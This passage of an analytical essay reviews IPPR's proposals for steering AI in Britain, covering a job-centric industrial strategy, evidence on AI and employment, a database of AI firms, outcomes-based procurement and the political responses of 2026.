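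### The job-centric industrial strategy

The 2024 study also contains an early version of Jung's case for steering AI, with employment as the goal. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan recommend a "job-centric industrial strategy", which a new central institution might coordinate. To protect existing jobs, the government would stop favouring automation in the tax system, consider subsidies for augmentation, and "ringfence" some tasks so that people stay involved in them. These might include medical diagnosis, therapy, judicial decisions and some creative work. Employers, unions and perhaps citizens' juries would help decide which tasks qualify.

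The government would also encourage new jobs in areas with low exposure, such as green industry and social care, and help people retrain. If demand for labour fell anyway, it could shorten working hours, tax the gains from automation and expand social security.

The argument for creating new jobs rests on further modelling. The researchers compared written descriptions of tasks to find similar, less exposed jobs that displaced workers could move into. Elementary administration would have to absorb newcomers equal to more than 75 per cent of its existing workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50 per cent, which would push wages down unless demand grew. Green industry could create up to 725,000 jobs by 2030, according to a figure the researchers cite from the government's climate advisers. That is far fewer than the 4.4 million jobs lost in the central case.

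Ringfencing is the most original proposal, but it has a drawback that the study plays down. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect services that keep their human workers to take up a growing share of the economy, because their costs won't fall as other costs do. That is good for employment in teaching and care, but it also keeps those services expensive. And a rule that protects a task for the sake of jobs could hinder a health mission if AI turned out to do that task better.

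### British jobs since the study

Integrated AI now exists. Powell notes that by 2026 AI agents could already send emails, edit files and book meetings. Researchers have so far measured much smaller effects on employment than those in the scenarios, but these effects fall on the workers the 2024 study identified.

Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, summarises two British studies. Henseke and colleagues found that by mid-2025 job postings in exposed occupations were 5.5 per cent below the level expected from earlier trends. Bouke Klein Teeselink found that highly exposed firms had cut employment by 4.5 per cent, almost entirely in junior roles, and had become 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had warned that entry-level workers were more exposed and that companies tended to stop hiring before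 they laid people off.

A larger study gives a reason to doubt the 40 per cent rule. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Postings fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. But two equally exposed jobs could fare very differently, depending on which of their tasks AI could do. A rule based only on the share of exposed tasks doesn't account for this difference.

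AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from everything else that was happening to the British economy. Vacancies fell by 43 per cent between spring 2022 and spring 2025, and McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* attributes much of the slowdown to broad forces such as higher interest rates and the rising cost of employing people. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others only partly solves this problem, because high interest rates may hit software firms harder than care homes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. In January 2026 the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* concluded that the evidence didn't yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

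Survey evidence on job losses from AI is inconclusive. In IPPR's May 2026 release, one worker in 25 reports having already lost a job because of AI. That would be about 1.3 million people across the whole workforce, which is hard to reconcile with the modest effects in the employment data. People who lose a job often can't know how much AI contributed.

Other forecasters have expected far less disruption than IPPR's worst case. In November 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *The impact of AI on the labour market* put the peak at between 60,000 and 275,000 displaced jobs a year, compared with an average of 450,000 job losses a year in Britain over the previous decade. The institute assumed that AI would create new demand for workers and draw displaced people back into employment, which IPPR's worst case rules out. It is too early to tell which assumption is right, because most organisations have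 only begun to adopt AI agents. Powell replies that clear data may arrive too late to act on. That is a fair argument for preparing, but not for treating IPPR's worst case of 8 million lost jobs as a forecast.

### What the firm database counts

The 2025 study instead examines what AI companies are trying to do. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan started from a directory kept by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, and added 63 organisations, including Palantir and IBM. They used an AI search tool to gather information on each from the web. A language model then reduced this to a sentence about the problem the firm was trying to solve, and GPT-4 judged how specific the product was. The researchers sorted the sentences into categories with clustering software and made some adjustments by hand. They checked the results for 50 firms and found the summaries accurate.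 They described their findings as indicative and experimental.

Of the 3,256 firms in the database, 85 per cent offer general tools, such as better analytics or customer service. The other 15 per cent tackle a specific problem in a specific sector, such as detecting damp in homes. Among 200 specialised health firms, 24 work on prevention, half as many as work on diagnosis. None of the 200 works on bringing schools, employers and local services together to improve a community's health. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan judge that only 9 per cent of 211 transport firms clearly serve the Labour Party's goal of an efficient, integrated and affordable system with lower emissions.

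In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung cite the 85 per cent figure as evidence that market forces alone won't steer AI towards public goals. The evidence is weak, because general tools can also serve specific public goals. The 2025 study notes that electricity transformed manufacturing through gradual changes in how factories worked. It also reports that GPT-4 generally beat BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg had built for finance. If general models keep overtaking specialised ones, a shortage of specialised firms may not matter much. The figures also don't describe a pure market, since 22 per cent of the firms had received public money.

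The share of firms working on prevention depends on how prevention is defined. A firm that detects damp could prevent a lot of asthma, but it would probably count as a housing business. Adding the 18 firms that monitor patients remotely would raise the share from 12 to 21 per cent. The researchers don't say what share would be right. Still, they found no firms in community health, which suggests that prevention gets too little investment, as there are economic reasons to expect.

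The transport figure of 9 per cent is less reliable. The researchers name three kinds of business that would serve the goal: transport on demand (no firms in their table), journeys that combine several modes of travel (two firms), and infrastructure and land-use planning (five firms). Together these make up only 3 per cent of the total, so the 9 per cent apparently also includes the 12 firms in traffic management. On the other hand, the researchers leave out 29 firms that work on operational efficiency, including fuel efficiency, although both efficiency and lower emissions are part of Labour's goal.

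All these figures count firms, so a start-up with three employees counts as much as Isomorphic Laboratories, the drug-discovery company that uses AlphaFold. This matters because the largest 5 per cent of AI companies earn 85 per cent of the revenue, according to government figures that Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026) cite in *Code, Capital, and Clusters*. The database also relies heavily on how firms describe themselves, and a young company has good reason to advertise a general product to as many customers as possible.

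Ashraf and colleagues began with the same UKRI directory, which then listed 3,280 organisations, and removed the incubators and funding bodies. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan don't mention doing this, and their starting total suggests they kept nearly every entry, so some of their "firms" may be incubators or universities. After adding new companies, Ashraf and colleagues had 4,392 entries. They also cite the government's count for 2024, which was 5,862, up 58 per cent in a year. IPPR's database is a little over half the size of the government's. The missing firms wouldn't change IPPR's percentages if they resembled the ones it included, but nobody has shown that they do.

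A larger list of AI companies would still be a poor measure of deployment, because many organisations use AI without selling it. A hospital that used a general model to find patients at risk of diabetes would be doing what Jung wants, but it wouldn't appear in the database.

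## What IPPR and governments did next

To find hospitals like this one, a government would have to record how organisations use AI as well as which firms sell it. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan proposed an "AI tracking unit" for this purpose in April 2025, in the same paper as the database. The unit would work across the Treasury and the departments for science and business. It would look for deployment gaps, draw up scenarios for jobs, and help ministers judge whether their attempts to steer AI were working. The paper's other recommendations set out how particular British institutions should put Jung's general idea into practice.

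### From missions to grants and purchases

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted ministers to divide each mission until they reached problems that a company could work on. Their example is a target to halve the gap in healthy life expectancy between England's richest and poorest regions by 2035. This differs from Jung's health target but leads to the same kind of problem, such as the food on sale to young people. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, similarly split its goal of reducing the impact of drought by 30 per cent by 2030 into problems such as farm innovation and risk management.

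Public money would then go to people working on these problems. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call this "technology push", and it makes products cheaper to develop. Innovate UK, which gives grants to businesses, and the state-owned British Business Bank would tie some of their funding to the listed problems, and firms working on them would get preferential access to public computing power and data. The boards in charge of the missions would decide priorities between departments. In April 2025 the researchers thought these boards had little real influence on departments or innovation agencies, which was a serious weakness in a plan that relied on them.

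With "demand pull", the state creates demand for developers' products by buying them, subsidising other buyers or lending to those buyers cheaply. KfW, a German public bank, turns part of a loan into a grant if the borrower meets an energy standard. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest that the British Business Bank try cheap loans for deploying AI.

IPPR's case for subsidies is weaker than its case for public purchasing. IPPR cites offshore wind, whose costs fell by more than 60 per cent between 2010 and 2021 with the help of guaranteed prices. Wind power was too expensive at first and became cheaper as companies built more of it, whereas AI has become cheaper very quickly without this kind of help. AI for preventing illness mainly lacks a customer with a reason to pay, and a temporary discount doesn't create one. The state has a reason to pay because it bears the cost of treating people who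 fall ill.

### Buying fewer hospital admissions

Public bodies usually buy a specified product, such as a software licence. In outcomes-based procurement, they specify a result and let the supplier choose the means. Powell and Jung suggest fewer hospital admissions as one such result.

Suppose a local health body looks after 10,000 older people with heart or lung disease, who would normally have 3,000 emergency admissions a year between them. It could pay £500,000 for software that predicts who is about to fall ill, and would owe that sum whether or not nurses used it. Or it could pay a supplier £1,000 for every admission below 3,000, which would come to £300,000 if admissions fell to 2,700. The supplier would then have a reason to add home visits and phone calls, because predictions alone would not reduce admissions.

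But admissions might have fallen anyway, for example because of a mild winter. If the health body chose people who had recently been in hospital, many of them would have needed less care the next year without any help. The health body therefore needs a comparison group, ideally similar people picked at random to get the service a year later. If admissions in an equally large comparison group fell to 2,790, the supplier probably prevented about 90 admissions and should get £90,000, though chance alone could easily produce a difference of 90 between groups of this size.

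The contract is hard to write too. A supplier paid for each avoided admission has an incentive to keep people at home when they need a hospital, so the health body must also track deaths and later emergencies. A small company may not survive a year or two without payment. An empty bed saves little money unless the hospital closes it or uses it for another patient, so the health body could owe the supplier money it hasn't saved.

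The precedents Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite have results that are much easier to measure. Governments agreed to buy Covid vaccines if they reached a minimum efficacy, typically about 50 per cent, which companies could test in trials with a control group. Finnish towns set energy standards for new low-carbon buildings, and a meter can show whether a building meets them. The researchers sensibly propose to start small, with a few large outcome-based contracts a year, training for officials and a central fund to share the risk. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, allows such contracts. But in 2026 Powell and Jung found that the government had very limited capacity to buy new technology this way, and they asked for a central team to do it.

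### The broader programme of 2026

In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung extended the argument to European governments and to four areas of policy.

First, they want governments to steer AI towards the uses with the greatest public benefit. Besides better procurement, they propose placing engineers in schools, hospitals and local government to find out where AI would help. They would also create markets through regulation, as Britain did by requiring carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars. For example, a rising share of data centres might have to use AI to shift their electricity demand away from peak hours.

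IPPR also wants to prepare whole sectors for AI. It argues that if a health service already fails to reach poor neighbourhoods, adding AI will widen the gap, so the government has to build up community health services as well. Companies need liability rules and a way to audit what AI agents have done, or many will be too nervous to use the agents. This is a good answer to the complaint that rules only slow adoption.

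The proposals on market power go well beyond the 2025 briefing. Powell and Jung point out that Nvidia has about 80 per cent of the market for AI chips and that three companies dominate cloud computing. They argue that competition authorities already have the powers to act, and that governments could support open-source models and small models that run on a user's device.

To share the gains from AI, IPPR proposes changing tax and subsidy schemes that reward firms for automating jobs, and considering higher taxes on income from capital. It would also give the public a stake in AI companies through sovereign funds, which could pay dividends or support people who lose their jobs. IPPR judges that governments have done the most to steer how AI is used and the least to share its gains.

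Some of this returned to proposals IPPR had made in 2023 and 2024, most of which Jung had left out of the 2025 briefing. By 2026 he and Powell thought incentives for useful products would achieve little if a few companies controlled the technology and kept the profits.

Powell and Jung make a newer argument about public backlash, citing a British survey in which AI had risen from tenth to third among perceived risks to humanity since 2022. They fear that people who see only the risks will demand bans on data centres or on AI itself, leaving governments unable to pursue a more careful policy. That gives politicians a practical reason to act, but it also tempts them to choose projects that look good over those that would help most. Preventing childhood obesity would take years to show results, while politicians could publicise an AI tutor almost immediately.

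Powell and Jung's treatment of safety is less convincing. They call safety essential because it "shows people that AI will not harm them", but say it isn't enough, since some risk will always remain and people will accept that risk only if they can see what AI is for. The main purpose of safety work, however, is to prevent harm. Powell and Jung doubt that anyone can be certain of making the latest models safe, so a government that promised safety would be misleading people. Visible benefits such as fewer hospital admissions may justify small risks, but they wouldn't make up for losing control of a very capable system.

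### Workers, news and sovereignty

IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot*, published on 29 May 2026, proposes giving workers more say over AI. Employers would have to tell staff how they use AI and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. Workers would sit on company boards. A levy would pay into a "portable benefits wallet" for each worker, who could spend the money on union membership, training or legal help and keep the wallet when changing jobs. In a survey IPPR published with the report, one worker in five said AI was making their job worse.

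Under this approach, employees and managers settle many questions in each workplace, whereas in the 2025 briefing ministers choose the goals after consulting citizens. Employees often know best whether a tool helps or merely speeds up their work. But they also have jobs to protect, so hospital staff might oppose a system that a health mission needed. IPPR's wallet suits people in insecure work better, because they may have no workplace in which to bargain.

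IPPR has also become more specific about news. In 2025 Jung classed personalised AI news among the uses too new to direct. Powell and Jung now report that Google's use of AI in search has caused a collapse in traffic to publishers. They want regulators to make Google negotiate fair terms with publishers and credit a range of sources in its AI answers. They also want stronger incentives for uses of AI such as fact-checking.

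In April 2026 Powell and Jung listed two more papers due that year, one on AI and health and one on preparing for AI's disruption of the labour market the way governments prepare for a pandemic. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. The health paper's absence matters more, because Jung has yet to describe an AI product that would prevent illness on a large scale.

IPPR's later papers have been about power over AI. *Bottleneck Britain*, published in August, blames weak enforcement of competition law on senior politicians and asks the government to tell the regulator that bold action against dominant firms is good for growth. In *Locked in*, published in November, Powell, Nayana Prakash and Jung note that the United States has already restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. They conclude that Britain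 is unlikely to control an essential part of the technology on its own and should pool its strengths with other middle-sized powers. This is much less optimistic than Jung's view in 2025 that a country could influence AI without building the models.

### From Paris to Burnham

Before the Paris summit in February 2025, IPPR asked governments for missions with measurable targets, funding and timelines. The largest announcement at the summit was InvestAI, the European Commission's plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it set no targets of the kind Jung wanted, and Britain and the United States didn't sign it. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that started with $400 million for AI in the public interest, was closest to his proposal.

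The Commission came closer to directing AI in October 2025 with its Apply AI strategy, which has goals for using AI in sectors such as health and education. It planned to put about €1 billion into the strategy. The comparison with InvestAI's €200 billion is rough, since most of that money was to come from private investors, but it supports Powell and Jung's view that Europe's efforts to direct AI are modest compared with its efforts to expand it.

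Britain has tried more of what IPPR recommends. Its AI Exemplars programme tests a small set of uses in health, education and justice, and an in-house team of engineers, the Incubator for AI, builds tools for public services. In its January 2026 review of the action plan, the UK government reported that 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using the team's software to take notes in meetings. It also planned trials of AI tutors that could eventually reach 450,000 children on free school meals. The tutors are meant to narrow the attainment gap between poorer children and others, a social goal that researchers could measure. Powell and Jung accept that such projects are useful, but complain that many only improve operations.

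The government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as complete. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Completing an action does not necessarily improve anyone's health or education. The government led its summary of the review with five zones for data centres, £68 billion of pledged investment and a tenfold rise in computing capacity, which fits IPPR's complaint about what ministers count as success. The full review does include some results for patients, such as halving the time to treatment for stroke patients.

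Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. Burnham's priorities are the cost of living, more power for the regions and social care funding, according to Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. It is unclear what remains of Starmer's five missions or their boards.

Burnham also abolished the science and technology department on his second day. He merged most of it into the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). That could suit IPPR's approach, since the Cabinet Office coordinates other departments. But Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science and technology committee, warned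 that the departments taking over the abolished department's work may lack the capacity to do it well, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026).

### How much of this is IPPR's doing

Several British policies resemble IPPR's proposals, but most have an earlier or simpler explanation.

| IPPR's proposal | Closest British policy | Difference or earlier origin |
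|---|---|---|
| A unit to track how people use AI | Future of Work Unit, announced January 2026 | Studies AI's effects on jobs, not the full range of its uses |
| Buying outcomes | A commercial strategy that favours "challenge-led procurement" | Clifford's action plan had already urged ministers to use their purchasing power |
| Engineers in frontline services | The Incubator for AI | The previous government set it up in 2023 |
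| A public stake in AI's gains | The Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million | Clifford had proposed the unit, whose purpose is to build up British firms |
| Tougher competition enforcement | Instructions to the regulator to favour investment | Runs against IPPR's advice |

The government's review of the plan doesn't mention IPPR. The Future of Work Unit is the measure IPPR is most likely to have influenced, because it came nine months after IPPR proposed a tracking unit. But others had also pressed ministers to act on AI and work. In August 2025 the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, called for a strategy using "every lever to shape technology towards good jobs" (TUC, 2025).

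IPPR claims direct influence on the government's ten-year health plan, and says core ideas such as a neighbourhood health service came from its research. Even if that is right, it concerns health policy, not AI. The Sovereign AI Unit also does not yet do what IPPR wants. Powell and Jung would use its returns to benefit the public, and how much of the gain stays in Britain depends partly on who owns the companies. Darling (2026) found in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned.

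IPPR's way of talking about AI has spread further than its policies. In a lecture on 30 November 2026, the Labour MP Darren Jones rejected both turning AI off and leaving it to the market, and said government should shape it to be "pro-worker, not anti-worker". That is close to Powell and Jung's position, though some sympathy is to be expected because IPPR's journal published the lecture (Jones 2026, in *A modern Britain*). Jones also mentioned a Ten Year Plan that Burnham is preparing, which would be an obvious place for new missions.

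### Answers from business, Washington and the safety debate

The TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, backed the report on worker power, but industry groups seem to have said little directly about IPPR's programme. Their responses to the government suggest where they would agree with it. In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the trade body techUK strongly welcomed the review of the action plan and asked for faster progress on existing policy. UKAI, another trade body, called Britain's approach to AI sovereignty too fragmented and wanted a unified plan, according to Woollacott's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (2026). IPPR could agree with that, but would also ask what British companies should build.

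The Tony Blair Institute and others who prefer to rely on the market put spreading AI across the economy ahead of choosing its uses. Powell and Jung concede that Europe needs to move faster on AI and that markets will eventually fill some of the gaps, but argue that uses with high public value and low profits will still come slowly. This is a sound argument for prevention, but it needs fresh evidence for each new use.

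American pressure may be a bigger obstacle than these objections. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside a technology deal with the United States, but efforts to agree on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules have stalled, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The US government has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. IPPR's proposals on market power would mostly affect American companies, so they could meet the same resistance. Powell and Jung answer that these companies can't afford to leave Europe if its governments act together. That is plausible, but it doesn't address tariffs or the US government's ability to restrict access to models.

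Many people worried about safety have meanwhile focused on the pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

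The calls to pace development concern what laboratories build, including models that the public never uses, whereas Jung advised slowing the adoption of products such as AI companions. A British regulator could slow adoption within Britain, for example by setting an age limit on companions, but this wouldn't delay the next frontier model, and Britain has little power over what laboratories build. A pause in training would still leave today's companions on sale. A government could support both policies, and slower development would give it more time to find good uses for existing models.
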